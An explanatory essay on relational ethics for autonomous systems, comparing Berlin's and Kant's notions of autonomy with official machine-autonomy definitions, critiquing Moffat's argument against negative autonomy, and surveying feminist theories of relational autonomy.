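# Relational ethics for autonomous systems: interdependence, negative autonomy and continuous human oversight

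## What does "autonomous" mean for people and for machines?

Relational ethics is an approach in moral philosophy that treats relations, rather than isolated individuals, as the primary object of moral concern. Some philosophers and sociologists now apply it to autonomous systems, a loose category that includes self-driving cars, weapons that find their own targets, and software agents that carry out long tasks for a user. They disagree with the usual way of thinking about these machines, starting with the word "autonomous", which described cities and people long before it described machines.

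"Autonomy" joins the Greek words for self and law. Greek writers applied it to cities that lived under their own laws rather than a foreign power's, and later philosophers extended it to individuals. In the broad modern sense, an autonomous person rules herself, meaning that she decides what to do for reasons she accepts as her own. This definition leaves open whether self-rule requires only that others leave her alone, or whether she also needs some capacity of her own or help from other people.

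### Negative and positive liberty

The best-known account of freedom as being left alone comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's 1958 Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. Berlin thought that people often confuse two questions when they ask whether someone is free. The first is how large an area she can act in without anyone obstructing her, and the size of that area is her negative liberty. The second is who or what controls her, and she has positive liberty, or self-mastery, to the extent that she controls herself.

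A woman who wants to be asleep by eleven is still scrolling on her phone at two. Nobody has stopped her from doing anything, so she has full negative liberty, yet she would admit that she is not in charge of her evenings. The next day she gives her flatmate the phone to keep until morning, whatever she says later. When she asks for it at midnight, the flatmate refuses. This interferes with her, but it also brings her closer to running her life as she intends.

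Berlin counted something as interference only if other people did it. A man who cannot jump ten feet into the air lacks an ability, and Berlin thought it eccentric to call him unfree for that reason. Going without help is likewise different from being obstructed, unless other people have arranged the obstacle.

Berlin was also wary of positive liberty. Once a theorist divides a person into a higher self that should rule and a lower self that should obey, a government can claim to speak for the higher self and coerce her in the name of her own freedom. The flatmate is harmless because the woman gave the order. If the flatmate took the phone unasked, on behalf of her "true" wishes, that would be a small-scale version of the coercion Berlin feared from states.

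In writing about machines, Berlin's "negative liberty" has become "negative autonomy", meaning autonomy understood as freedom from outside interference. Replacing "liberty" with "autonomy" causes problems because, in the most influential philosophical theory of autonomy, being autonomous requires much more than non-interference.

### Kant and the self-given law

That theory comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). For Kant, a will is autonomous when it acts on a law that it gives itself. The law must be a principle that a person could will everyone to act on, and it binds her whatever she wants. In Kant's example, someone who tells the truth to protect her reputation takes her rule from a desire, and she would have no reason to keep it if lying became safe. Kant calls this heteronomy, rule by something other than the will itself. She would be acting on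 her own law if she told the truth because she could not will lying as a general practice, even if a lie could bring her no discredit.

Kant distinguished autonomy from mere independence. At the start of the third part of the *Groundwork*, he defines a free will negatively, as one that can act without alien causes determining it. He calls this definition unfruitful because it covers only what a free will lacks, and then argues from it to a positive concept. A will is a kind of cause, and causes work according to laws. A cause that followed no law would be absurd, so a free will must follow some law too. Since nothing alien to the will can supply that law, the will must supply its own, and Kant calls this autonomy.

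Philosophers still dispute whether Kant's argument gets all the way to morality, because a will might apparently bind itself to a selfish rule. That dispute doesn't affect the distinction between independence from alien causes, where Kant starts, and self-legislation, which is his conclusion. His "alien causes" are also broader than Berlin's interference because they include a person's own cravings, so the woman scrolling on her phone at two in the morning is heteronomous even though nobody is disturbing her.

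The word "autonomous" keeps very little of this meaning when applied to machines. In *Reconfiguring Human Autonomy*, the philosophers Anzalone, Achella and colleagues (2026) contrast the traditional meaning of autonomy (freedom, responsibility, self-legislation) with what machines achieve, which is learning, adaptation and action without supervision. Official definitions support this contrast and mostly concern supervision.

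### Official definitions of machine autonomy

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system. Article 3(1) covers machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes such systems as having "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention. "Some degree" is broad enough to include a program that ranks job applications for a recruiter as well as a driverless taxi. The legislators clearly considered autonomy in this sense compatible with supervision, since the same Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

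The US Defense Department's definition is narrower. Under its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, a weapon is autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", but this changed little because the revision also defined an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch noted in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023).

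The definition covers only what the weapon does "once activated", so it excludes everything people do to design, test, load and launch it. The full text, which appears in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes operator-supervised weapons, whose operators can override them. A weapon can therefore be autonomous while a person watches it and is ready to override it, as long as it doesn't need that person to select and engage targets.

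Even so, "can" may refer to what a system is able to do or to what its users allow it to do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that is able to fly an entire mission alone. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. The Altius looks autonomous by capacity, but its users operate it as a semi-autonomous weapon. The article classifies weapons by use, and counts one as fully autonomous only if it is both able and authorized to select and engage targets without a person. Under that definition, a commander can change a weapon's category without changing its software. The category also does not imply much sophistication, since the Israeli Harpy, which could detect and destroy radar emitters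 in the early 1990s, arguably already met the Pentagon's technical definition.

Researchers who study software agents use a similar idea. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how to evaluate such agents, takes autonomy to be an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. It quotes OpenAI's description of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". The phrase is odd because the agent is independent in how it does the work, but the task is still someone else's.

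### The driving levels

Engineers have defined the division of labour between person and machine in the most detail for cars. SAE International, a professional association of automotive and aerospace engineers, publishes the standard reference, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. It defines six levels, which differ in who steers and controls speed, who watches the road and responds to it, and who performs the "fallback", the response when something fails or the car leaves the conditions it was designed for.

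| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Person | Person | Person | Any |
| 1, Driver Assistance | System does one, person the other | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Person, who must be ready to respond | Limited |
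| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

The important difference for a passenger is between Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3, she may stop watching the road but has to take over when the system alerts her. At Level 4, she may fall asleep, because the system can bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, without her.

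SAE International warns against reading the levels as a scale of machine intelligence. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, although automating a car to Level 3 on open roads in bad weather is a much harder technical problem. The levels also describe the roles that a manufacturer intends, regardless of what happens on a particular drive. A driver who dozes off in a Level 3 car is still responsible for the fallback, and a Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 while a test driver sits behind the wheel ready to take over.

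Remote human help complicates the scheme. A feature that relies even occasionally on a remote person to perform the fallback belongs at Level 3, but remote advice is harder to classify. After Waymo robotaxis stalled in San Francisco intersections during a power outage, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the level depends on what a car does while it waits for an answer. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, it is at Level 4. If it pauses in a live traffic lane, which a human driver would not do, Level 3 is arguably the better label.

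J3016 avoids the word "autonomous" for several reasons. Robotics researchers had long used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions "independently and self-sufficiently", but casual use stretched it to cover everything a system does, until it meant no more than "automated". This broader use hides whether a so-called autonomous vehicle depends on communication or cooperation with outside entities for important functions such as collecting data. If it does, J3016 would call it cooperative. J3016 allows that some driving systems may really be autonomous, if they perform all their functions self-sufficiently. Ordinary usage is also inconsistent. Some people reserve the word for Level 5, others apply it at every level, and some American state laws apply it from about Level 3 up. In jurisprudence, autonomy means self-governance. Even the most advanced driving system runs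 on algorithms and obeys its users' commands, so the word is a misnomer in that sense.

Engineers have drawn a distinction close to Kant's, and a second one, between freedom from interference and self-sufficiency, that Berlin's account helps to explain. A car that stops working when it loses its data link is free from interference but not self-sufficient. The phrase "without human intervention" blurs the two properties, because an intervention can obstruct a machine or help it. The official definitions mostly concern whether a machine can do a specified task without people. Whether people may still intervene is a separate question, as the Pentagon's operator-supervised weapons show.

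### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role. With a human *in* the loop, the system waits until a person acts or approves. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, the system acts by itself and nobody can intervene. A patient is in the loop if her insulin pump proposes a dose and waits for her to press a button. She is on the loop if the pump doses by itself while she can see what it is doing and suspend it. She would be out of the loop if the pump gave her neither a display nor a way to stop it.

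In weapons policy, according to Just Security, "in the loop" roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" its operator-supervised one. The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine describes a similar progression, from current systems in which a human initiates actions to future ones in which AI initiates them under human monitoring. It also says that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

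The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a standard with no agreed definition. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and commentators keep citing a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which may describe present practice. In mid-2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so the 2023 wording may not last.

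All of these terms describe a person's position relative to one decision at one moment. They leave out the technician who updates the software that night and the worker who labelled the images used to train it, although the system would not run without them.

Relational theories of autonomy hold that people can govern themselves only with the support of others. Moffat (2023), in *Relational Approaches to Autonomous Systems Ethics*, applies this idea to machines, which need so much monitoring, modifying and updating that none is ever truly free of human intervention. Defining machine autonomy as the absence of people leaves out the relations that make the machine work, and so omits much of what an ethics of such machines should examine.

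## What is the argument against negative autonomy in machines?

Moffat wants to replace the negative definition of machine autonomy, not adjust it. He is a sociologist at Lancaster University who trained as a philosopher and wrote his thesis on Kant and Schelling. He writes in *ELSI, Workshops, and the things in-between* that he began by asking whether an autonomous system is the same thing as a rational mind. His 2023 paper argues that negative autonomy gives no guidance on what a system should do, describes no real system, assumes isolated rational agents, and makes autonomy look morally neutral. The steps of the argument are set out in order below, and the second is an unstated premise added here.

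1. Engineers and ethicists usually call a system autonomous to the extent that nobody outside it interferes with what it does.
2. A good conception of machine autonomy would describe real systems accurately and help people decide how those systems should behave.
3. Freedom from interference implies nothing about what a system will do or should do.
4. A system can run without interference only because people keep monitoring, modifying and updating it, along with the systems connected to it.
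5. Therefore no real system is autonomous in the negative sense.
6. The negative conception treats a system as an isolated agent that reasons its way to the best means to its ends. This is a poor model of how people decide, and of the social settings in which systems work.
7. Because the negative conception sets no moral conditions, people who use it come to see autonomy as morally neutral, although technologies shape how people live.
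8. Therefore the negative conception fails both as a description and as a guide.
9. A qualified version, which admits that systems need some intervention, would still leave out the benefits people want from systems and the new social arrangements that systems create.
10. Therefore an ethics of autonomous systems should start from interdependence.

Moffat objects that the negative model neither captures the realities of these systems nor meets the ethical demands people might make of them. This objection depends on an unstated premise that a conception of autonomy should do both. An engineer who uses "autonomous" only to record whether a vehicle needs a driver could agree that the word gives no ethical guidance and not see that as a flaw.

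The negative conception of autonomy is common. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, find that independence is the dominant notion of autonomy in AI research. One definition they quote measures the autonomy of unmanned vehicles by their independence from an operator. Two others go beyond non-interference and require an agent to have an agenda or goals of its own.

### Is negative autonomy really Kant's?

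Moffat traces many of the philosophical foundations of negative autonomy to Kant. This is the weakest part of the paper, because Kant's autonomy is self-legislation, which requires more than being left alone. The abstract treats the two as the same, describing the negative model first as an "absence of interference" and then as "independently giving a rule to oneself". A robotic lawnmower working undisturbed in an empty garden fits the first description but not the second, since its manufacturer wrote all its rules.

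Moffat cites a 2013 book, *The Autonomous System* by De Gyurky and Tarbell, as evidence that Kant's model reached engineering. The book refers to a "Noumenon network" of processes behind a machine's functions, using Kant's term for a thing as it is apart from anyone's experience of it. But one book that borrows Kant's vocabulary is weak evidence of where a whole field got its idea of autonomy.

Kant would have agreed that freedom from interference gives no guidance, since he called the negative definition of freedom unfruitful for much the same reason. Hooker and Kim use his positive conception to reject the AI field's usual one. They hold that an action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons can explain it, and that reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent. They treat ethical principles as conditions that coherent reasons must meet, so no autonomous action can be unethical.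 For example, someone who lies because deception is convenient is adopting that policy for everyone with the same reason. If they all followed it, nobody would believe the lies and lying would no longer be convenient, so her reason is self-defeating.

Hooker and Kim's conception of autonomy also allows considerable interference. They imagine a self-driving ambulance whose designer programmed it to use its siren on non-emergency trips to save time. If every ambulance did this, drivers would ignore sirens and the ambulances would save no time. Suppose the ambulance were an agent in Hooker and Kim's sense, and an engineer blocked the siren on those trips. On their view, she would not have compromised its autonomy, because coercion that prevents only unethical behaviour never does, whereas on the negative conception she would have reduced it.

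Their argument's obvious weakness is that it gets part of its result by definition. They don't count a machine that harms people as autonomous, but that doesn't make the machine less dangerous. Even so, they show that someone can replace negative autonomy with an account of individual reason that doesn't mention relations. Moffat moves from the failure of negative autonomy to interdependence as if there were no alternative. Because he treats Kant as a source of the problem, he never considers Kant's account as a rival solution.

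The mistake about Kant has a limited effect on the rest of the paper. Engineers' conception of autonomy may be poor wherever they got it, and it still gives no guidance about what a machine should do. But many useful descriptions, such as "battery-powered", don't give that guidance either. The criticism matters when people treat independence as a goal and assume that more of it is always better, as some do. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, complain that most research on autonomy has pursued complete independence as a "holy grail". Their example is a US Navy programme founded on the belief that more autonomous machines would let the Navy run large ships with smaller crews.

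### Does upkeep rule out autonomy?

The claim that no system is ever negatively autonomous depends on what period the word "autonomous" covers, though it sounds like the most damaging of the four charges. Engineers usually have a particular task in mind. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) presents the US Defense Department's definition of autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, "within specified boundaries", self-governing.

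When an engineer calls a robot vacuum cleaner autonomous, she means only that nobody intervenes while it cleans. The vacuum could not keep working for long without people, who empty its bin, cut hair out of its brush and update its software. But they do this between cleanings, so the vacuum's dependence on them doesn't contradict the engineer's claim.

Moffat's argument has a second gap. He defines negative autonomy as acting without being deliberately impeded, and cutting hair out of a vacuum cleaner's brush doesn't impede the machine. To treat upkeep as interference, he has to count help as a kind of obstruction. His conclusion would follow if he instead defined negative autonomy as needing no help from anyone, but hardly any engineer claims that for a machine.

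The Pentagon's advisers conceded the point about dependence years earlier. The Defense Science Board wrote in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that there are "no fully autonomous systems just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers", a remark Bradshaw and colleagues quote with approval. The board also stressed that human operators supervise all autonomous systems at some level, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012). Yet it thought the military was using too little autonomy and urged it to use more. So people can accept everything Moffat believes about upkeep and still want machines to do more on their own.

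His charge does hold against the engineers' definition when people help during the task, for example by steering a stuck delivery robot from an office while its customers think it is driving itself. How often this happens varies between systems. *Compulsory Autonomy in AI*, a related feminist argument, goes further by treating dependence on human labour as intrinsic to AI. On this view, AI's promoters describe each case of dependence as a fault that engineers will soon fix, and so avoid admitting that the dependence is permanent. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* likewise describes machine autonomy as a performance that hidden workers support. These claims need evidence about how much work people do and whether the amount is falling, and Moffat's paper offers none.

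Bradshaw and colleagues, themselves specialists in human-machine systems, make a better version of the upkeep objection. They too separate freedom from outside control, which they call self-directedness, from self-sufficiency, and they argue that designers must balance the two. If people let a machine direct itself in situations it can't handle, they are trusting it too much. If they control a capable machine at every step, they get less from it than they could, as NASA did when a large team of engineers micromanaged the early Mars rovers for fear of an expensive failure. Someone who knows only that nobody interferes with a machine can't tell whether leaving it alone is sensible or reckless. One can make this objection to negative autonomy without denying that autonomous machines exist.

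### Isolated reasoners and missing knowers

Moffat takes his picture of the isolated rational agent from the computer scientist Virginia Dignum's *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Dignum describes the dominant approach to AI as individualistic. In this approach, an agent has consistent beliefs and fixed preferences, and it picks the best available means to its ends. She grants that the approach needs few assumptions, applies to a wide range of situations and yields testable predictions.

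One objection to negative autonomy is that it mostly suits tasks for which the agent has, or can get, all the information it needs. People often act from habit or convention, or because somebody has power over them. An agent may also adapt to its surroundings without accounting for how its actions change them. For example, a navigation app that sends every driver down the same quiet street to avoid a jam will soon create a jam there.

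But Dignum criticizes rationality, and a machine can be free from interference without being rational. A robot vacuum that turns in a random direction whenever it hits a wall works without interference but doesn't weigh options. A planning program might calculate the best option at every step but still wait for a person to approve each one. Criticism of the rational agent therefore applies to negative autonomy only where a designer has combined rationality with freedom from interference.

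Moffat also argues that if human decisions aren't exclusively rational, there is no reason to expect machine decisions to be. This doesn't follow, because people reasonably expect calculators to be good at long division even though they are bad at it themselves. Dignum's own conclusion, that a system that has to deal with people needs a realistic model of how they behave, is narrower and easier to defend.

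Elsewhere Dignum comes close to the upkeep charge when she writes that AI systems function "misleadingly, in an autonomous manner" only if enough people do the classification, collection and maintenance behind them. She uses this to argue that people and organisations should answer for the results, because they decide what to automate and whose data to use, and that nobody should pass that responsibility to the machine. This argument works even if engineers keep their definition of autonomy, because a machine that does a task alone still has owners and builders.

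The philosopher Alison Adam asks instead whose knowledge a system contains. Her 1995 feminist critique of AI examined two flagship projects, Cyc and Soar. Keyes and Creel (2022), in *Artificial Knowing Otherwise*, retell her case using her later book. Cyc's engineers tried to write down common sense fact by fact. They tagged as knowledge, rather than belief, the claim that a driver in late twentieth-century America was unlikely to get a ticket for going less than five miles an hour over the limit. Adam pointed out that the driver's race, age and gender, and the kind of car, might all affect the chances of a ticket. Soar's designers based its problem-solving on studies whose only subjects were young male students at one technical institute. Both teams used a small group's way of thinking to represent everyone's.

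Moffat blames this neglect of other people's knowledge on the "rationalist logic of negative autonomy". Cyc fits that explanation poorly, because people were heavily involved in building it and entered its contents by hand. Adam's complaint was about which people did this. Her work supports the relational interest in who takes part, but it also shows that adding people to a system may not solve the problem.

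Keyes and Creel extend the warning to machine learning. They report that technology companies have used complaints about biased facial recognition to justify bringing more diverse populations into their surveillance systems. As an alternative, Adam proposed a legal advice program for people who had suffered an injury. Most such programs at the time predicted whether a case would succeed, but hers would show users similar past cases and let them decide whether to go ahead.

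### Does the definition make autonomy look neutral?

Moffat relies on the political theorist Langdon Winner for the charge of moral neutrality. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) criticised the habit of seeing technologies as neutral tools that people can use well or badly, and called them "ways of building order in our world". One of his examples is a tomato harvester developed by University of California researchers. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although they produced more tomatoes than before. By the late 1970s, an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost. Winner knew of nobody who had accused the developers of plotting this, but the harvester still changed who had land, work and power in rural California.

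Winner distinguished two claims about technology and politics. The stronger claim is that a technology requires a certain social order, as Plato thought a ship at sea required one captain and an obedient crew. The weaker claim is that a technology is strongly compatible with a certain order, as advocates of solar power argued when they linked it to local democracy. Moffat presents the solar argument as Winner's own view, but Winner was reporting the advocates' view. Moffat goes beyond both claims and argues that technical systems and social conditions produce each other, so that making autonomous systems both depends on industrial capitalism and sustains it. He has no case study like the tomato harvester to show this happening.

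The harvester is good evidence that machines aren't neutral, but not that the negative definition leads people to think they are. Legislators can define an explosive by its chemistry, without moral terms, because they care about explosions. Official definitions of machine autonomy work the same way, since the EU's AI Act and the Pentagon's directive both pair theirs with duties of human oversight or judgment. The charge is even harder to accept because Moffat quotes Kant's claim that autonomy is the ground of human dignity, and nobody who took autonomy from Kant would think it had no ethical value.

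Winner's point still applies, because a company gives some people power over others when it decides which tasks a machine will do alone and who can stop it, however the company defines autonomy. Winner adds that people have the most choice when they first introduce a technology, before investment and habit have fixed the arrangement.

### Would a qualified version be enough?

Moffat thinks the negative definition of autonomy fails even if its defenders admit its limits. He argues that it leaves out the benefits people want to create and the "generative capacities" of design and use, meaning their power to bring new realities into being. Suppose a hospital calls its delivery robot autonomous because it takes medicines from the pharmacy to the wards without anyone steering it, and openly adds that technicians service it every night. This description still leaves out how the robot may change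 people's work. For example, the nurses who used to collect the medicines may stop talking to the pharmacist, and the porters may spend their shifts freeing the robot from lifts.

The definition leaves out what happens to the hospital's nurses and porters, but the hospital can study that without changing what it means by "autonomous". Moffat's objection succeeds only if the definition makes people less likely to study it.

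The best support for Moffat's conclusion comes from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies that sorted machines into "levels of autonomy" and found them counter-productive, because they drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. It recommended that designers decide explicitly how to divide functions between the person and the computer, and expect the division to change during a mission. This was the judgment of experienced people rather than a measured effect, but it carries some weight because the board wanted more autonomy in the military and had no reason to favour Moffat's conclusion.

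It also suggests that better engineering might be enough. Bradshaw and colleagues came to the word "interdependence" by thinking about teamwork. They suggest that, on a job that keeps changing, little could be more troublesome than a colleague who does every task perfectly alone but can't coordinate with anyone. Designers could build machines that coordinate well without adopting any view about where moral significance lies. Moffat's further step to a relational ethics needs separate support from moral philosophy.

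### What Moffat concedes

Moffat describes his paper as largely conceptual, expects criticism for its lack of data, and says it remains to be shown how relational ideas would work in building autonomous systems. He also admits that the approach could make "too much mess" by connecting everything to everything. When the researcher Kate Crawford tried with Vladan Joler to map all the relations behind a single Amazon Echo speaker, she found the job far more complicated than they had expected. Telling a company that all relations matter does little to help it decide which to attend to first.

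Moffat's most important concession is that some parts of these systems probably have to follow negative, individualistic models of autonomy to work. He gives no examples, but Bradshaw and colleagues describe a clear one. NASA designed its Remote Agent software to direct distant spacecraft without human intervention, because signals from Earth would take too long to arrive in an emergency. If Moffat accepts cases like this, he has to treat freedom from interference as a legitimate design feature. He can still reject it as the definition of a whole system or as an ideal for every system.

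Borrowing a phrase from the geographer Louise Amoore, he calls the human in the loop "impossible" because the decisions are too complex for a human monitor to have much effect on them. His paper therefore does not support adding an operator with an approval button and changing nothing else. He has in mind much wider human involvement, from design and manufacture to use and disposal, including programmers, community advocates and policy experts. He does not specify how much say any of them should have, or who among them could stop a system that was going wrong.

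## What does relational autonomy claim about people?

Relational theories of autonomy grew out of feminist philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, early feminist writers distrusted autonomy because they thought it presupposed a person who needs nobody and reasons without emotion. On that view, a woman who valued her family and friends could be autonomous only by turning away from them. But without the concept of autonomy, feminists found it hard to say what a woman loses when other people run her life. From the late 1980s, several philosophers therefore kept the ideal of self-government and tried to describe it in a way that fits people who depend on one another.

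### The self-made man

In 1989 the legal theorist Jennifer Nedelsky objected to a tradition that took "self-made and self-making men" as its model of autonomy. *Relational approaches to personal autonomy* (Lee, 2023) illustrates her objection with the painter Paul Gauguin, who left his family and his job as a stockbroker in Paris to paint in the south of France, Tahiti and Martinique. Admirers saw this as autonomous, although he had depended on his family's support. Nora, in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, also leaves her family to be free, but her husband tells her that she is a wife and mother before anything else. The ideal of the self-made man is misleading because it hides the help he gets, and women face greater penalties than men for following it.

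Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected the alternatives in their 2000 volume *Relational Autonomy*. They called "relational autonomy" an umbrella term because the accounts it covers share little beyond the view that selves are social. Linda Barclay argued the same year that people can develop autonomy only within a society, and that even as adults they keep it partly by remaining in a network of relationships.

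Marilyn Friedman, herself a relational theorist, thinks Nedelsky's complaint goes too far. In her chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), she points out that no major philosophical account makes autonomy a matter of opposing one's community. Nedelsky calls independence a myth, and at one point describes it as deciding without being subject to anyone else's preferences, judgments or choices. But her own account of autonomy, as finding "one's own law" rather than accepting one from outside, sounds much the same. Friedman would keep independence as a worthwhile goal, especially for people whom others dominate. If a woman learns to think critically from her church and then uses that ability to criticize it, her judgment is still independent, even though she needed the church's teaching to reach it.

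Friedman's point narrows the complaint usefully. Nobody is self-sufficient, but people can still make up their own minds.

### Causes of autonomy and parts of autonomy

*Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy* (Martin, 2024) separates two claims that people can make by saying autonomy is relational. The causal claim is that relationships help a person acquire and keep the abilities she needs to govern herself. The constitutive claim is that certain relationships or social conditions are part of what autonomy is, so nobody can be autonomous without them, whatever her abilities.

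A girl who learns to swim from her father can still swim after he dies, because he was only a cause of her ability. But no one can be a tenant without a landlord, because having a landlord is part of being a tenant.

Few philosophers deny the causal claim. It allows exceptions, since a determined child might learn to think for herself in a household that punishes her for it. It also allows that some causes may need to continue, since someone can slowly lose confidence in her own judgment after her friends move away. The constitutive claim is much more controversial because it allows no exceptions.

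In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) uses an example from the philosopher Marina Oshana to show the difference. Two women come to endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological process, but one of them lives in a society that gives her no way out. If social conditions matter only as causes, the women are equally autonomous, because their psychology is the same. If social conditions are part of autonomy, the woman who could leave is more autonomous.

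### Reflection and skill

Procedural accounts judge whether a preference is autonomous by how a person came to hold it or how she relates to it, whatever the preference is for. On Harry Frankfurt's influential version, a preference is autonomous if she identifies with it wholeheartedly. But a hypnotist could implant both the preference and the identification.

John Christman avoids this problem by looking at the preference's history. On his account, a desire is authentically a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting critically on how she came to have it. By alienation he means judging the desire negatively or reacting to it with negative emotion. Her reflection can be hypothetical, so she doesn't have to examine every desire.

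Friedman's own account is also procedural. She thinks people act autonomously when they act on wants that they have endorsed on reflection and that express what they deeply care about. This reflection can involve emotions and need not be conscious or highly deliberate. Both philosophers treat social relations as causes. A bad upbringing can damage someone's ability to reflect, but someone who has the ability despite such an upbringing can be autonomous.

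Diana Meyers thinks of autonomy as a competency, a set of coordinated skills for discovering, defining and directing oneself. In her view, the self takes shape as a person uses these skills, so there is no true self hidden beneath her upbringing. When a person faces a moral choice, she asks herself, "Could I bear to be the sort of person who can do that?" To answer, she has to imagine several options and their likely results, notice whether she feels shame or pride, and consider whether those feelings are justified.

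People learn these skills from others, often unevenly. Meyers thinks Western upbringing helps girls with self-discovery by encouraging them to be emotionally perceptive, but hinders their self-definition and self-direction. In her view, boys tend to have the opposite problem. A woman might therefore handle particular decisions well without ever having seriously considered whether to become a mother.

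In *Autonomy, Relationality, and Feminist Ethics*, Keller (1997) suggests that an adult with few of Meyers's skills could gain them by practising them in conversation. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to give up her job to nurse her father. A friend can mention options she has missed, such as part-time help, and ask her to imagine what a year at home would be like. But only the woman can work out whether she would be ashamed to refuse, and whether that shame would be justified. A friend who tells her, "You'd never forgive yourself," oversteps by claiming to know her values for her. Keller calls this a dialogical model of autonomy, in which other people can take part in the deliberation but the woman must work out for herself what she values.

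### Answerability and control

Andrea Westlund includes other people in her definition of autonomy. On her account, a person governs herself if she is disposed to answer for the commitments that guide her actions when others challenge them. She doesn't have to persuade her critics or change her mind. Westlund imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate place in life. Only one is prepared to take criticism seriously and respond to it, so only she is autonomous in this respect.

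Westlund calls her account constitutive because one can't define answerability without mentioning other people. Khader classes it with accounts of a person's psychology, because even a hermit with no actual critics could have the disposition to answer critics. Khader's classification is more useful for comparing theories, because Westlund's account doesn't require society to treat people in any particular way.

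Oshana holds that a person is autonomous if she has actual power and authority over the important affairs of her life, within a framework of values she has set for herself. One of her examples is a contented slave who freely chose bondage and whose master may never punish him. He isn't autonomous, because he is still subject to the master's whims. A competent prisoner who has just been released is autonomous even if he would prefer to go back, because nobody now controls his life.

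Critics find this too strong. Meyers points to "firebrand, adventure-loving resisters" who thrive on defying oppressive norms. Mackenzie, in her own chapter of Veltman and Piper's collection, shares Oshana's concern about control but notes that people under severe constraint can clearly still govern themselves. She thinks philosophers have been talking at cross-purposes, because autonomy has three dimensions:

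- *Self-determination* is having the freedom and opportunities to make and carry out important choices.
- *Self-governance* is having the skills to choose in ways that fit one's own identity and commitments.
- *Self-authorization* is regarding oneself as entitled to run one's own life and answerable for how one does it. It typically depends on recognition from others.

Each dimension comes in degrees and affects the others. A woman whose colleagues constantly belittle her may stop trusting her judgment, and then use it less well. But a person can also have much of one dimension and little of another, as when someone has every opportunity but no sense that her life is hers to direct.

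### The wife who defers to her husband

The philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career. She rarely forms interests of her own, counts those she does form as less important than his, and is perfectly happy with this.

On a procedural account, a deferential woman can be autonomous. She passes Christman's test if she could reflect on how she came to defer without feeling alienated from her deference. Friedman would accept her as autonomous if deference expresses her deepest commitments, but as less autonomous than a woman who rejects norms that devalue autonomy.

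Paul Benson objects to Christman with the example of a successful student who spends a great deal of time and money on her looks because she has absorbed the fashion industry's standards. Benson argues that she might not have resisted these standards even if she had watched herself acquiring them, because they are too deeply ingrained. The wife's contentment could likewise show only that her upbringing was effective.

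Westlund would judge the wife's autonomy by how she responds to questions. Suppose a friend asks why she agreed to move. If she can say only that her husband thought it best, and has to ask him what to say next, she isn't answering for herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the wife as Hill describes her would almost certainly fail this test. But Lee notes that a deferential wife could pass if she were disposed to explain why she prefers this life.

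On Oshana's account, the wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient".

Small changes to the story show the differences. In each version below, the wife could reflect on her upbringing without feeling alienated from her deference.

| Version of the wife | Procedural (Christman) | Dialogical (Westlund) | Constitutive (Oshana) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only her husband's reasons; has no money and no way to leave | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
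| Gives her own reasons; has no money and no way to leave | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Gives only her husband's reasons; has her own income and could leave | Autonomous | Not autonomous | More autonomous than the other two |

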